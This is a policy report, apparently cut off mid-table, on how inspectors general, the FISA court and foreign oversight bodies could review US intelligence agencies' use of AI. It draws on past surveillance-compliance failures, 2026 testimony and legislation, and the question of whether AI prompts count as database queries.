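The Inspector General Act of 1978 entitled inspectors general to "all records" available to their agencies. In 2010, FBI lawyers began to argue that this did not override other laws restricting the disclosure of grand jury testimony, wiretap recordings and credit reports. The bureau began screening documents before giving them to the Justice Department's inspector general, and senior department officials had to approve the release of some of them. Michael Horowitz, who became inspector general in 2012, objected that officials under review should not decide what their reviewer could see. In August 2014, 47 inspectors general wrote to Congress about this and similar disputes at other agencies.

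The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel mostly sided with the FBI in July 2015, concluding that Horowitz could obtain the protected material for many of his reviews but not all. Congress responded with the Inspector General Empowerment Act, which became law in December 2016. The Act gives inspectors general timely access to all of their agency's records despite any other law, unless Congress has passed a provision that expressly mentions the inspector general and limits that access. An agency covered by the Act can no longer withhold AI logs by citing a general privacy or surveillance statute. The Act doesn't govern the inspectors general of the CIA or the intelligence community, whose own statutes have separate access clauses.

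The defense secretary's veto is an express limit that the Act leaves in place and may have strengthened. A 2013 text of the provision on Justia, a legal website, let the secretary stop an audit, investigation or subpoena but did not mention barring access to information. The current text does, and the 2016 Act is the only later amendment that the code lists for the provision.

### How a request for AI logs could fail

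A hypothetical case shows how these rules would work together. An analyst tells the intelligence community's inspector general that a manager at the Defense Intelligence Agency is using a frontier model to compile profiles of American journalists. The inspector general wants three months of session logs from the manager's office, including the documents the model retrieved.

A dispute over jurisdiction could cause the first delay. The Defense Intelligence Agency has its own inspector general, and the Pentagon's inspector general also covers it. By law, the offices must decide "expeditiously" which of them will investigate. If they can't agree, the director of national intelligence and the head of the department decide, even if the complaint concerns a project one of them approved. The director could also stop the community-wide inquiry, and the defense secretary could stop one by the Pentagon's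 inspector general.

If the inquiry goes ahead, the inspector general must give the head of the agency reasonable notice before inspecting it, and the manager might hear of the inquiry that way. The investigators have no account on the agency's AI system, so they ask agency staff to export the sessions. An administrator who reports to the manager could leave some out. The investigators would be unlikely to notice unless they could check the export against other records, such as logins, or against hashes of the log held by an outside body.

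The agency can't refuse access just because a session contains compartmented material, but it could delay the work further by approving each investigator slowly. If the agency treated the sessions as intermediary records, it could also have deleted them when the profiles were finished. A subpoena to the model's vendor would produce nothing if the contract required zero retention.

The analyst might also want the complaint to go to Congress as an "urgent concern", a formal category for serious abuses in intelligence work. The inspector general would then have 14 days to decide whether the complaint was urgent and appeared credible. If so, the director would have another seven days to forward it to Congress. Fourteen days is very little time to settle a jurisdictional dispute, obtain the logs and read them, so the inspector general might have to rule on the complaint without seeing any of the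 logs.

### Fox's testimony of June 2026

Christopher Fox, the inspector general for the intelligence community, told the House Intelligence Committee that many of these obstacles are routine. In a statement for a closed hearing on June 24, 2026, Fox said his office could not "look directly under the hood" of other agencies. He accused career intelligence officers of "delay, deter, deny" tactics, including pretending not to understand requests, which he said could stretch an investigation of a few weeks into months or years.

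Fox was asking Congress for more power and had every reason to choose his worst cases. The three long delays he described in most detail don't show agencies refusing to provide records:

- An intelligence employee bought illegal firearm parts from a Chinese company. Fox's office learned of it in February 2023 and waited 19 months for the Justice Department to decline to prosecute, while the employee kept a job and a clearance.
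- A contractor searched 159 people's security files without authorization in June 2021. The office waited 16 months to coordinate with the FBI before it could interview the contractor, who kept working in the intelligence community for another 15 months.
- A former senior official allegedly lobbied intelligence employees over contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. The investigation opened in March 2021, but the first interview with the official took place in December 2024, after delays in coordinating with the Justice Department.

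The second case most closely resembles misuse of an AI system. The files contained personal histories and foreign contacts, which a foreign spy service could have used to choose people to recruit. The two waits totaled 31 months. Faster access to search records would probably not have shortened them much, because Fox attributed the first to coordination with the FBI, and the second came after the interview.

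A fourth case better supports the complaint about access. In January 2026 Fox received an urgent complaint about how one intelligence agency had investigated employees of the national intelligence director's office. He asked the agency and its inspector general for all their records of the matter. That inspector general's office replied that it knew of no "responsive documents", although it had begun its own review eight days earlier. Fox said that at the 14-day deadline he was not confident his team had the evidence it needed. This is only Fox's account, and his public statement did not name the agency.

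In its report for October 2025 to March 2026, the office said it had no technical access of its own to most records outside the national intelligence director's office. It often had to get them through units that were close to the people under investigation or even led by them, which it said created "opportunities for concealment or obstruction". The office asked for secure systems that would allow direct access, though it also said that other inspectors general generally cooperate.

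An agency's own inspector general can have a quite different experience. Robert Storch, then inspector general of the NSA, reported in early 2022 that the agency had fully cooperated and had not tried to interfere, possibly because his office was part of the NSA, while Fox's has to obtain records from other agencies. An agency's own inspector general may therefore get AI logs more easily, though it is also closer to the people it investigates.

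Fox said his office received 52 urgent complaints in five fiscal years and that "systemic delays" had affected how they were handled. Seven arrived in the latest six months, and the office judged none of them both urgent and credible. One alleged that an official had told a subordinate to collect intelligence on Americans, contrary to the rules. The office rejected it partly because the agency had no records to support it, though the complainant had also said that no collection took place. If the complaint had been about an order to an AI system, a complete log would have confirmed the order or provided good evidence that no one gave it.

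The office also completed 11 investigations in those six months and reported substantiating the allegations in two. In one, a contractor had helped others obtain fraudulent professional certificates. In the other, an employee had promoted a private business on a Top Secret computer system. Most of the rest concerned retaliation, contracts and conflicts of interest. The office oversees programs that employ about 120,000 people and cost roughly $100 billion a year. It would need more staff, probably with different skills, to review AI sessions regularly.

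Delays may have causes other than resistance from other agencies. A whistleblower alleged that Tulsi Gabbard, the former director of national intelligence, had restricted the sharing of intelligence for political purposes. The complaint took nine months to reach congressional leaders, according to Legis1, a website that covers Congress. The law allows three weeks when the inspector general finds a complaint urgent and credible.

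### The Parity Act and the House intelligence bill

Fox asked Congress to pass the Intelligence Community Inspector General Parity Act of 2026, H.R. 9209. The bill would let Fox's investigators carry firearms, make arrests and execute warrants, as investigators for 25 other inspectors general already can. Representative Rick Crawford, chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, introduced it on June 9, and Senator Chuck Grassley, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced a companion bill, S. 4712, the same day.

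The sponsors argue that secrecy makes it hard to build a case prosecutors can use. In the House Intelligence Committee's *Crawford Grassley Act to Provide IC Inspector General with Critical Law Enforcement* (2026), they called this a significant reason the Justice Department declines to investigate more than 75 percent of the cases the office refers. Fox's office says FBI agents often don't know the compartments and agency cultures involved. Its own trained investigators could shorten waits like those in Fox's first three cases, though prosecutors would still decide whether to bring charges.

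The bill would do much less about access to logs. It has only two operative provisions, both about law enforcement powers, and neither mentions agency systems. Fox told the committee that inspectors general need explicit power to inspect every system "without exceptions for novel technologies", but the bill doesn't provide it. He also said the bill would let his investigators compel testimony, which its text does not expressly do. They could seize evidence with a search warrant, but a judge issues one only if there is already probable cause to suspect a crime. A warrant might help in the invented case of the journalists, once the analyst had given enough detail, but it would not allow the office to search thousands of ordinary sessions, even a sample of them, for unreported abuses.

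The House intelligence bill for fiscal 2027 would give Fox the same law enforcement powers, Federal News Network reported. Neither it nor the Parity Act appears to have become law, and both will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January. Democrats won both chambers in November (Curlee, 2026, *After Good Faith*), so Crawford and Grassley will lose their chairmanships.

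### What inspectors general have caught and missed

The best precedent for an audit of AI logs is a 2007 review of national security letters, which the FBI uses to demand phone, bank and credit records without a judge's approval. Congress ordered the review, and Glenn Fine, then the Justice Department's inspector general, carried it out. The FBI had made more than 143,000 requests in these letters from 2003 through 2005 and had itself identified only 26 possible violations. Fine's staff read 77 case files in four field offices and found 22 more possible violations in 17 of the files.

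A small sample of original files turned up almost as many problems as the FBI had found nationwide in three years. The sample was too small to give a reliable national rate, and some of the violations occurred because companies mistakenly sent the FBI more than it had asked for. But the audit still showed that the FBI's self-reporting had missed a large share of the problems. Fine's staff could find these problems without a tip about any particular case, because Congress had told them to look and they could read the files themselves.

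The NSA's inspector general, George Ellard, described a different kind of abuse in a September 2013 letter to Senator Grassley. His office had confirmed 12 cases since 2003 in which people deliberately misused the agency's surveillance systems, often to spy on partners or former partners. They came to light in very different ways:

- A service member searched for six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend on his first day with access. A review of the search records found this four days later.
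- A foreign woman who worked for the US government suspected that an NSA employee she was seeing was listening to her calls, and told a colleague. Investigators found that he had monitored nine women's phone numbers over about five years.
- An employee admitted in 2011, before a polygraph test, that he had looked up his girlfriend's phone number in 2004.
- Another employee told security staff that she had targeted a foreign number she found in her husband's phone because she suspected an affair.

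The service member's case shows how quickly a routine check of search records can work. When the agency depended on a confession or a victim's suspicion, an abuse could stay hidden for years. The letter could count only discovered cases, so 12 is a minimum. Personal misuse is also easier to recognize than an improper official program, because a girlfriend's phone number has no obvious place in an analyst's work, while a search for a protest leader's number might look like an ordinary assignment.

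Inspectors general have been least effective when senior officials denied them access. The NSA's inspector general did not learn of President Bush's warrantless surveillance program until August 2002, about ten months after it began. In December 2003, according to Barton Gellman's book *Angler*, the inspector general and the agency's acting general counsel asked to see the legal opinion behind the program, but David Addington, Vice President Cheney's counsel, refused. Five inspectors general jointly reviewed the program only after Congress required it in 2008, more than two years after the press revealed it.

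The NSA inspector general's office has since found problems through ordinary inspections. In 2022 it reported that analysts had not always followed court-approved procedures when searching for Americans' data (The Washington Times, 2022). The agency already knew about this kind of search and had rules for it. But if an official ran an AI project in a compartment that the inspector general had never heard of, the office would have no reason to inspect it.

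### Audits of AI in national security agencies

Several inspectors general have examined AI in intelligence and defense. The Pentagon's inspector general announced an evaluation of AI at the NSA in August 2020 and terminated it in July 2021, Inside Defense reported. The office restarted the work the next month with the NSA's inspector general. They planned to assess how the NSA was integrating AI into signals intelligence (the interception of communications and other electronic signals) and whether it was following Pentagon and intelligence community guidance, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Announcement of the Joint Evaluation of the National Security Agency Integration* (2021). The two offices issued the classified result, the *Joint Evaluation of the National Security Agency's Integration of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), on October 17, 2022, about six weeks before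 OpenAI released ChatGPT. It therefore could not have assessed how analysts use the frontier models released since.

Other audits have mainly looked at whether agencies were ready to use AI and had the right policies. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration's intelligence office were in the early stages of integrating AI. The FBI had published an AI policy, created an ethics council and made an inventory of its AI uses, which a later auditor could use to choose which systems to examine. An Energy Department audit criticized slow progress in adopting AI for intelligence work, according to OODA Loop's *Department of Energy Inspector General Notes Impact of AI Doomerism*. In November 2024 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the department's main AI office was overdue on some of its work, and described this as part of a series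 on the department's use of AI (DoD Office of Inspector General, 2024).

An auditor can find that an agency has an AI policy without learning whether anyone follows it. The public descriptions of these audits don't mention inspectors reading a sample of real exchanges between officials and a model, as Fine's staff did with the FBI's letters. The classified NSA evaluation may have included such a test. The public version of Fox's latest report lists 12 ongoing audits and inspections, none specifically about AI, though it omits details of some sensitive projects. Fox's office says its earlier work with Congress on AI in the national intelligence director's office led to several provisions in the 2026 intelligence act.

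### The 2025 dismissals and their effects

On January 24, 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, with immediate effect. One was Robert Storch, the Pentagon's inspector general and formerly the NSA's, who had announced the Pentagon's AI audit two months earlier. Trump did not give Congress the 30 days' notice or the detailed reasons that the law requires. Storch and seven others sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the dismissals broke the law, but she declined to reinstate the eight because Trump could give notice and dismiss them again 30 days later. The notice rule can therefore delay a dismissal and make it more public, but gives inspectors general little lasting protection.

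Trump has since dismissed others, bringing the total to over 20 by October 2026, according to *Inspectors General Live!* (Goldsmith, 2026). *Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026) reported that in 2025 his administration also put a hold on funding for the council that coordinates inspectors general across the government. *From Watchdogs to 'Lapdogs'* (Katz and Alms, 2026) described canceled reports and deleted web pages as well as the firings. Goldsmith, a law professor who once headed the Office of Legal Counsel, also lists recent Supreme Court decisions on presidential power, including *Trump v. Slaughter*, that a president might invoke against an inspector general regardless of the statute.

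In 2025 The Washington Post reported that the Director's Initiatives Group, a team Gabbard had set up, sought emails and chat logs from the largest intelligence agencies. It planned to use AI to search them for signs that officials were undermining the president's agenda. Fox told the House committee that such groups arose because inspectors general had been too passive. But a team that answers only to the director lacks even an inspector general's limited independence and has no similar duty to report to Congress. With access to AI usage logs, it could learn which analysts had asked a model whether an order was legal or looked for evidence against an official claim.

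Goldsmith argues that inspectors general can still matter, and cites a recent example. In September 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general, Platte Moring, and two others published a report on the war with Iran. Although Trump had nominated Moring and Hegseth had endorsed him, they reported that the war had caused shortages of strategic munitions, which Hegseth had denied, and gave new details of damage to American bases. Hegseth knew about the report long before its release and could have tried to stop it under his national security powers, though Goldsmith thinks it is debatable whether they applied. If he had tried, he and Moring would both have had to explain the decision to Congress.

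Inspectors general published the report because the law requires one every quarter on overseas military operations that last more than 60 days. In 2019 Trump told the acting defense secretary to stop these reports, but Glenn Fine, then the Pentagon's acting inspector general, told officials that he had a legal duty to continue and did so. The White House later pushed him out after other inspectors general chose him to lead oversight of pandemic spending, but the reports continued. Congress could similarly require inspectors general to sample classified AI sessions every quarter and report how many broke the rules. They could then do this without waiting for a complaint, and a missing report would alert Congress that someone had interfered.

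## The FISA court and its review of surveillance query logs

Unlike even the most independent inspectors general, the FISA court is outside the executive branch. Its judges supervise a secret database. Agencies must log certain searches of it and give written reasons for them, so the court is the closest existing equivalent to an outside body reviewing AI usage logs. But the judges rarely see the logs and rely mostly on what the Justice Department tells them. Several of their rulings describe violations that went on for years before anyone told the court.

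### How the court works

The chief justice chooses eleven federal district judges to sit on the FISA court for up to seven years while they keep their ordinary caseloads. In a typical case, a government lawyer asks a judge for permission to wiretap one person in the United States, and nobody appears for the target. The judge must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or working for one.

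Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (not to be confused with Section 702 of the Senate's intelligence bill) lets agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from US companies without individual warrants. The agencies also collect messages that Americans send to those foreigners. Once a year, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence certify what kinds of intelligence they want and submit rules for choosing targets, for limiting the storage and sharing of Americans' information, and for searching the stored messages. A FISA court judge decides whether the rules satisfy the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, and whether the agencies are likely to follow them. If not, the government must correct the problem within 30 days or stop the collection.

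The judge can appoint outside advisers, usually lawyers with security clearances, who may argue against the government but don't represent anyone under surveillance. Two advisers took part in the review that led to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). The opinion approved that year's rules on March 18, 60 days after the government submitted them.

The same judge had just refused a new certification aimed at drug trafficking. He found that it would probably collect much more information about Americans, and that the rules for searching and sharing that information were inadequate. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence dates the denial to February 20, 2025, and the approval of a new counternarcotics certification to April 9. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Government Surveillance Reform Act* (2026) states that the court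 has never rejected a certification outright, which seems to overlook this order. Refusals are rare, but the possibility of one gives the judges leverage that a congressional committee asking for logs doesn't have.

### One search from the keyboard to the judge

Suppose an FBI agent suspects that a foreign government is trying to recruit an American engineer. To find out whether the engineer appears in messages the government has already collected under Section 702, the agent searches them for the engineer's email address.

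An FBI agent who wants to search Section 702 data for an address belonging to an American must first choose to include that data in the search. The search must be reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence, and since 2024 the FBI may not search this data solely to find evidence of a crime, with narrow exceptions. Because the address belongs to an American, the agent must label it that way, write down the reason for the search, and get approval from a supervisor or an FBI attorney (The American Prospect, 2026). Justice Department lawyers must audit the search within 180 days. If the search broke the rules, they send the FISA court a compliance notice, and the judge can ask questions, order a remedy, or consider the violation at the next yearly review.

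| Step | Record | What the judge takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The agent labels the search term | A mark showing whether it belongs to an American | The label is correct |
| The agent gives a reason and gets approval | The reason and the approver's name | FBI software treats every such action as a search |
| Justice Department lawyers audit the search | Their finding | They had all the searches and judged them fairly |
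| The department notifies the court | A compliance notice and a quarterly total | The notice is prompt and complete |
| The judge orders a remedy | A court order | The agency has carried it out |

The judge therefore depends on self-reporting at every step. Agents' initial labels are particularly important because the full audit covers only searches marked as involving Americans. A quarterly report to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court from December 2024 disclosed 2,275 such searches and another 56 that staff had wrongly marked as not involving an American. Justice Department lawyers can find some of these mistakes because they also check some unmarked searches when they review field offices.

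Notices can also be late. The NSA must tell the Justice Department within five business days if a target turns out to be an American or in the United States. The NSA began moving to a new reporting system in August 2024, and late notices rose from 63 in the three months through August to 889 in the next three. The judge ordered the government to explain the delays, but had learned of them from the government's own reports.

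### The rulings of 2009, 2011 and 2017

The first major failure involved telephone records. From 2006 the court let the NSA collect records of most Americans' calls, showing which numbers called which, on condition that analysts search them only for numbers they had specific grounds to link to terrorism. In January 2009 the Justice Department told the court that the NSA had been automatically comparing each day's new records with an "alert list" of 17,835 numbers. Only 1,935 of them met the court's standard, although the NSA had repeatedly told the judges that all of them did.

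Judge Reggie Walton wrote in March 2009 that the NSA had violated the safeguards so often that they had "never functioned effectively." The government explained that no single person at the agency had fully understood how the system worked. For about six months, Walton required the NSA to get the court's approval for each number it wanted to search, except in emergencies. Frontier models could cause the same problem, since an agency might honestly describe its rules to a judge without knowing what the software does with the data.

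In 2011 the government disclosed that the NSA's collection from internet cables was picking up bundles of messages, including some sent between people in the United States. Judge John Bates wanted to know how many, so NSA staff reviewed by hand 50,440 of the roughly 13 million items collected over six months. From their results, Bates estimated that the agency could be acquiring as many as 56,000 purely domestic messages a year. He ruled that some of the agency's procedures violated the statute and the Fourth Amendment, and noted that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about a major collection program. The NSA tightened its rules, and he approved them that November.

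One of the new rules banned searches for Americans in the data from internet cables. In October 2016 the government told the court that NSA analysts had been making such searches far more often than it had disclosed. The agency's inspector general had already found some of them in a review of early 2015. Many of the improper searches happened because some search tools included the forbidden data unless analysts remembered to exclude it. At a hearing in October 2016, the court blamed the late disclosure on an institutional "lack of candor" at the NSA and called the matter a very serious Fourth Amendment issue. Judge Rosemary Collyer recorded this in her ruling of April 2017. By then the NSA had decided to stop the most intrusive part of the collection, which gathered messages that merely mentioned a target.

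The 2011 case shows that a judge can press for a measurement and get one, rather than only wait for reports. NSA staff did the counting, though, and Bates had no way to repeat it.

### FBI searches for Americans

In 2018 Congress required agencies to record every search term associated with an American. The FBI proposed to keep a single log of all its searches that didn't separate out those for Americans. After the FISA court objected, the bureau explained the practical difficulties but left its record-keeping rule unchanged, according to Lawfare. The court ruled against the FBI in October 2018, and its appeals court agreed on this point the next year. The FBI then had to record which search terms belonged to Americans. A court could similarly tell an agency to add a missing field to its AI logs.

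The best-known figure on FBI misuse is about 278,000 improper searches, mostly from 2020 and early 2021. News organizations reported it in their coverage of an opinion that the court issued in April 2022 and the government released in May 2023. These included searches for 133 people arrested during the protests after the murder of George Floyd, and a single batch search for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The analyst who ran the batch said the campaign was a target of foreign influence, but the Justice Department found that only eight of the search terms had a sufficient connection to foreign influence.

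A single poorly justified batch request can add thousands of searches to the total, so the total doesn't measure how many officials broke the rules. An AI agent that generates its own searches could run an equally large batch in response to a one-line question, and the official might not know about it.

### The Carter Page applications

The court also failed to detect serious errors in one of its ordinary wiretap cases. Between October 2016 and June 2017, its judges approved four FBI applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, reported 17 significant errors or omissions in the applications. They omitted, for example, that Page had been an approved contact of another US agency, a fact that made some of his meetings with Russians look less suspicious. An FBI lawyer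 had altered an email on this point and later pleaded guilty. After the report, the department conceded that the last two applications had lacked a sufficient basis.

Horowitz next tested whether other applications had similar problems. The FBI requires agents to keep a file of documents supporting each fact they give the court. His staff first reviewed 29 applications and found that the FBI couldn't locate four of the files, and the other 25 all had apparent errors or unsupported facts. His full audit in September 2021 counted more than 400 violations of the file rules in the 29 applications. It also found files missing or incomplete for at least 179 more of the 7,000 or so applications approved since 2015. Most of the errors were minor, and the department judged only a few important enough to report as material.

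The judges had no access to the FBI's files and no opposing counsel to point out what the applications left out. Horowitz found the errors by comparing the applications with the original documents. A judge reviewing classified AI use would have the same problem if agencies supplied only summaries of their logs.

### The argument that the system worked

Defenders of the program can say that most of these cases reached the court because the government's own checks found them. The Brennan Center for Justice rejected this argument in its commentary on the 2018 ruling, noting that the ruling was already the fourth major opinion in ten years to document substantial violations. The center also described the facts that support the argument. Justice Department audits had found violations, the department had reported them, and the court had largely sided with its outside advisers and ordered remedies.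 The public learned of the ruling because a 2015 law requires the release of significant opinions.

FBI compliance has improved by the available measures. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reported the share of reviewed searches that failed the legal standard as follows:

| Opinion | Searches that failed |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 1.8% |
| April 2024 | 4.2% |
| September 2024 | 1.1% |
| March 2025 | 0.9% |

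The last figure represents 171 failures among 19,364 searches. The figures came from reviews of different field offices, so part of the variation may reflect which offices the auditors visited. In one office the rate was 11.6 percent. The 2024 law that renewed Section 702 also wrote many of the FBI's internal safeguards into statute. According to Holland & Knight (2026), Representative Jim Jordan, who had opposed that law, said in 2026 that its reforms had made "a huge difference."

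The number of searches for Americans has also fallen, from as many as 3.4 million in 2021 to 7,413 in 2025. Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* attributes part of this to the change that made agents opt in to searching Section 702 data, and part to a new way of counting. The FBI used to count every search but now approximates the number of people searched for. Some staff also told the inspector general that "audit fatigue" had made colleagues reluctant to search the data at all. If they avoided useful searches as well as improper ones, closer review harmed security, and detailed review of AI logs could do the same.

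### Searches the FBI did not log

A more basic flaw in all the recent figures is that they leave out searches made with a tool the FBI did not count as a search tool. With this "participants filter", an agent could open the messages to and from a foreign target, see a list of everyone who had been in contact with the target, and read the messages of an American on the list. The FBI treated this as sorting results it already had, so agents didn't record reasons and probably didn't get approval.

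Justice Department lawyers learned of the tool in August 2024. In February 2025 they told the court that picking a participant was a search of the raw data after all. The FBI turned off the tool, but the lawyers said they did not "presently have access to historical data" that would show whether earlier searches had been lawful. Goitein (2026) pointed out in testimony in January that nobody therefore knows how many searches for Americans agents made this way or how many broke the rules. The Brennan Center for Justice's *FISA Section 702* (2026) adds that the reported improvement in compliance can't be relied on, because no one had audited these searches.

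The case shows that the court's safeguards depend on how an agency classifies an action in its software. Every safeguard in the table above could have worked as intended and still missed every search made with the filter. It is reasonable to suspect that similar tools exist, and a judge reportedly found some in 2026.

### The secret ruling of March 2026

On March 17, 2026, the FISA court approved another year of Section 702 surveillance but objected to filtering tools at the FBI, the NSA and other agencies, according to Nextgov's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026). The ruling is still secret. The New York Times, citing the administration's unclassified talking points, reported that the judge counted uses of these tools as searches for Americans and ordered the agencies to rebuild them. VPNLab.io's *Senators* (2026), which summarizes this and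 later reporting by WIRED, says the Justice Department is appealing parts of the ruling and the FBI has turned its participants filter back on after rebuilding it.

Senator Ron Wyden, who has read the opinion, wrote to colleagues in June that it described "serious abuses" affecting Americans' rights, and directed them to a classified summary they could read in a secure room at the Senate (Wyden 2026). Wyden is a longtime critic of the program, and his public letter doesn't identify the abuses. But Tom Cotton, the committee chairman, and Mark Warner, its vice chairman, neither of whom shares Wyden's general position on surveillance, had also asked the administration to release the opinion.

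The law required the government to release the opinion within 180 days, by September 13. In July, Todd Blanche, now attorney general, had answered "Yes" when asked in writing whether he would meet the deadline. In *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, published on October 29, Laperruque (2026) accused the administration of breaking the law to hide its misconduct. EPIC sued for the document on November 24. Rijo (2026) reports in *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* that the intelligence director's office had agreed in October to handle EPIC's request quickly and then stopped replying.

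Congress missed its original April 20 deadline to renew Section 702, passed two short extensions, and then let the statute lapse on June 12 for the first time since it created the program in 2008. The Washington Examiner's *Congress misses deadline to pass extension of key spy program* (2026) attributed the collapse of the talks to anger over one of President Trump's appointments. EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* blamed Republican leaders for refusing to hold votes on reforms.

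Congress had still not renewed the law in late November, but the surveillance continues. McDaniel (2026) explained in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* that collection may go on until the court's latest approval expires on March 17, 2027. The opinion that Congress most needs to judge the program is therefore also the program's only current legal basis. Most of the public debate relies on leaks, talking points and letters.

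### Whether an AI prompt counts as a query

In March 2026 the advocacy group Restore the Fourth argued in *Why Bother "Querying" FISA Databases When You Can "Prompt" Instead?* that AI could make the rules on searches obsolete. It warned that an agent could avoid logging and justifying a search for an American by asking a chatbot to find all the messages likely to contain evidence of terrorism. The group relied on a New York Times report that Anthropic had told the Pentagon it was willing to let the NSA use its model on material collected under FISA. The group had no evidence that any agency had used a model to avoid the rules, and OpenAI's February agreement excluded the NSA.

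The statute defines a query as the use of one or more terms to retrieve Americans' communications, or information about them, from the collected data. How well a prompt fits this definition depends on what the agent asks and what the software does in response.

If the agent asks for everything the engineer has written, the model will probably search a database using the engineer's address. That search is a query under the ordinary meaning of the definition, even though software entered the address. The practical risk is that the model might search through a shared account that doesn't require a label, a reason or an approval.

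A prompt that names nobody is harder to classify, and Restore the Fourth's concern is strongest for such prompts. An agent might ask which of a target's contacts seem sympathetic to a protest movement. A model could compare the meaning of the contacts' messages without using any term that identifies an American, and still return a list of Americans. The agent would have no American's name to mark, so the log could record this as an ordinary search and the full Justice Department audit would miss it.

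The agent might also retrieve a foreign target's messages lawfully and then ask the model to summarize what one American said in them. An agency could describe this as analysis of existing results, as the FBI did with its filter. The Justice Department eventually rejected that reasoning for the filter, and the 2026 ruling reportedly did the same for similar tools. This suggests the court would treat such a prompt as a query, but the ruling is secret and partly under appeal, so outsiders cannot rely on it.

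The court has already questioned automated searches. Its 2025 opinion discussed an NSA system that could search Section 702 data for identifiers the agency was already tracking under a separate presidential order, without anyone confirming that each search met the legal standard. The government replied that stopping these searches would significantly reduce the quality of its intelligence, and later concluded that they were lawful. The judge was not fully persuaded and demanded more information. An AI agent that chose its own searches would raise the same legal question, and its search terms would be harder to predict.

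Restore the Fourth wants the law to count a separate query, requiring a warrant, for each American whose communications a model takes in. This would close the gap, but one summary of a large set of messages could then require thousands of warrants. A narrower rule could apply only when a model retrieves an American's messages by name or singles out an American in its answer. Agencies would still need a reliable way to identify Americans, and the FBI's labeling errors show that this is difficult even for trained staff.

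The outcome of a separate dispute over warrants would also affect AI. In *United States v. Hasbajrami*, a federal trial court in New York held that the government generally needs a warrant to search Section 702 data for an American, even if it collected the data lawfully, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*. If higher courts adopted that view, agencies would have more reason to argue that a prompt isn't a search. The Government Surveillance Reform Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in March, would require a warrant to access Americans' messages in the database, with exceptions such as emergencies. Because the requirement would apply to access, there would be less room to argue about what "query" means.

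### What the court could require of AI logs

Under its existing powers, the court could examine how agencies use AI on Section 702 data during the yearly review. It could refuse to approve search rules that didn't cover prompts, or require agencies to log each database search a model makes and link it to the official's request. It could also ask for a count of model answers that identify Americans. The statute allows the court to choose advisers for their expertise in communications technology as well as in law, so it could appoint some who understand the software.

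A 2025 order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court already bears on AI. The NSA requires a human analyst to review Section 702 information before the agency distributes it, and the court ordered the government to report promptly any change to this rule and any case in which staff or software bypassed it. If the rule had covered the chatbot-written report on the Chinese ship, the analyst's involvement might have been enough to satisfy it. But human review means little if the reviewer simply accepts the model's answer, and the court would need the session log to see what the analyst had checked.

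The logs would contain secret messages, so the court's privacy rules would apply to the logs too. The judge found that agencies' existing records of staff activity on classified systems probably contain some raw Section 702 data. The FBI had not enforced the training required for staff who could see those records. The bureau must also generally delete unreviewed raw messages about five years after the authorization to collect them ends. A complete AI log could conflict with that rule by preserving a message deleted from the main database. An agency could remove the message from the log and keep the record of who asked for it, when and why, but only if the log stored the two separately.

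An agency's system can fail to delete data for years without the court knowing. A coding error in a November 2020 update stopped an FBI system from deleting some old emails and chats. The system kept about 72 million items too long, and staff opened more than 130,000 of them after their deletion dates. The court could ask for tests of AI systems before approving their use, instead of waiting for agencies to discover such errors.

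### Limits on the court's jurisdiction

The court's authority comes from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which mainly covers surveillance inside the United States, collection from US companies, and surveillance of Americans abroad. Intelligence agencies carry out most of their other overseas collection under Executive Order 12333, which the president can change and the court does not supervise. For example, the judge could question searches of Section 702 data by the NSA system that worried him in 2025, but not the agency's reasons for tracking the foreigners involved under the executive order.

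The court has no general authority over military operations, covert action or cyberattacks, whatever tools the government uses. It could not have reviewed the use of Claude in the Maduro raid or of Maven before the strike in Minab. If the intercepts in the ship case came from Section 702, the court's rules on storing and sharing them would have applied, but the court could not have judged whether the military should board the ship. It also does not supervise commercial data, such as phone locations, that agencies buy from brokers and could give to a model.

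Congress could extend the court's jurisdiction, perhaps by requiring yearly approval of any AI system that searches large collections of Americans' data. Judges already do similar work under Section 702. Having them review targeting logs after a strike would be legally harder. The Constitution limits federal courts to cases and controversies, and courts have defended the FISA court's one-sided hearings partly by comparing them with ordinary warrant applications. A judge auditing past military operations would have no application to approve or surveillance to stop. The eleven judges would also need their own investigators, because the court now depends on the Justice Department to find violations.

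## Oversight bodies outside the United States

Other democracies mostly use two kinds of body to review secret work. Parliamentary committees, like those in Congress, consist of elected politicians with a small staff. Specialist bodies work outside parliament and usually include judges, lawyers or technical experts. Some specialist bodies can search an agency's computers directly, which the US intelligence community's inspector general generally cannot do. Specialist bodies may also often examine an operation that is still running, which the committees usually may not do. Even so, British inspectors failed for years to notice that MI5, the domestic security service, was storing data unlawfully.

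### Parliamentary committees and current operations

In October 2026 Malik and colleagues compared legislative oversight bodies in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, France, Germany and India. They scored each on its right to classified material, power to compel disclosure, ability to meet in secret and to publish findings, and authority over AI or cyber operations. All but India's defense committee had some legal right to classified material. But they concluded that at most one of the six, the US intelligence committees (counted as one body), could lawfully receive notice of a particular planned or ongoing operation, and only for operations under Title 50.

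In several countries, the law that gives legislators access to secrets also bars them from seeing information about individual operations. Malik and colleagues think governments granted this access on the understanding that legislators would not second-guess operations in progress. The table covers four of the six countries plus Canada, which the paper discusses but does not score.

| Committee | Limit on reviewing a current operation | After the operation ends |
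|---|---|---|
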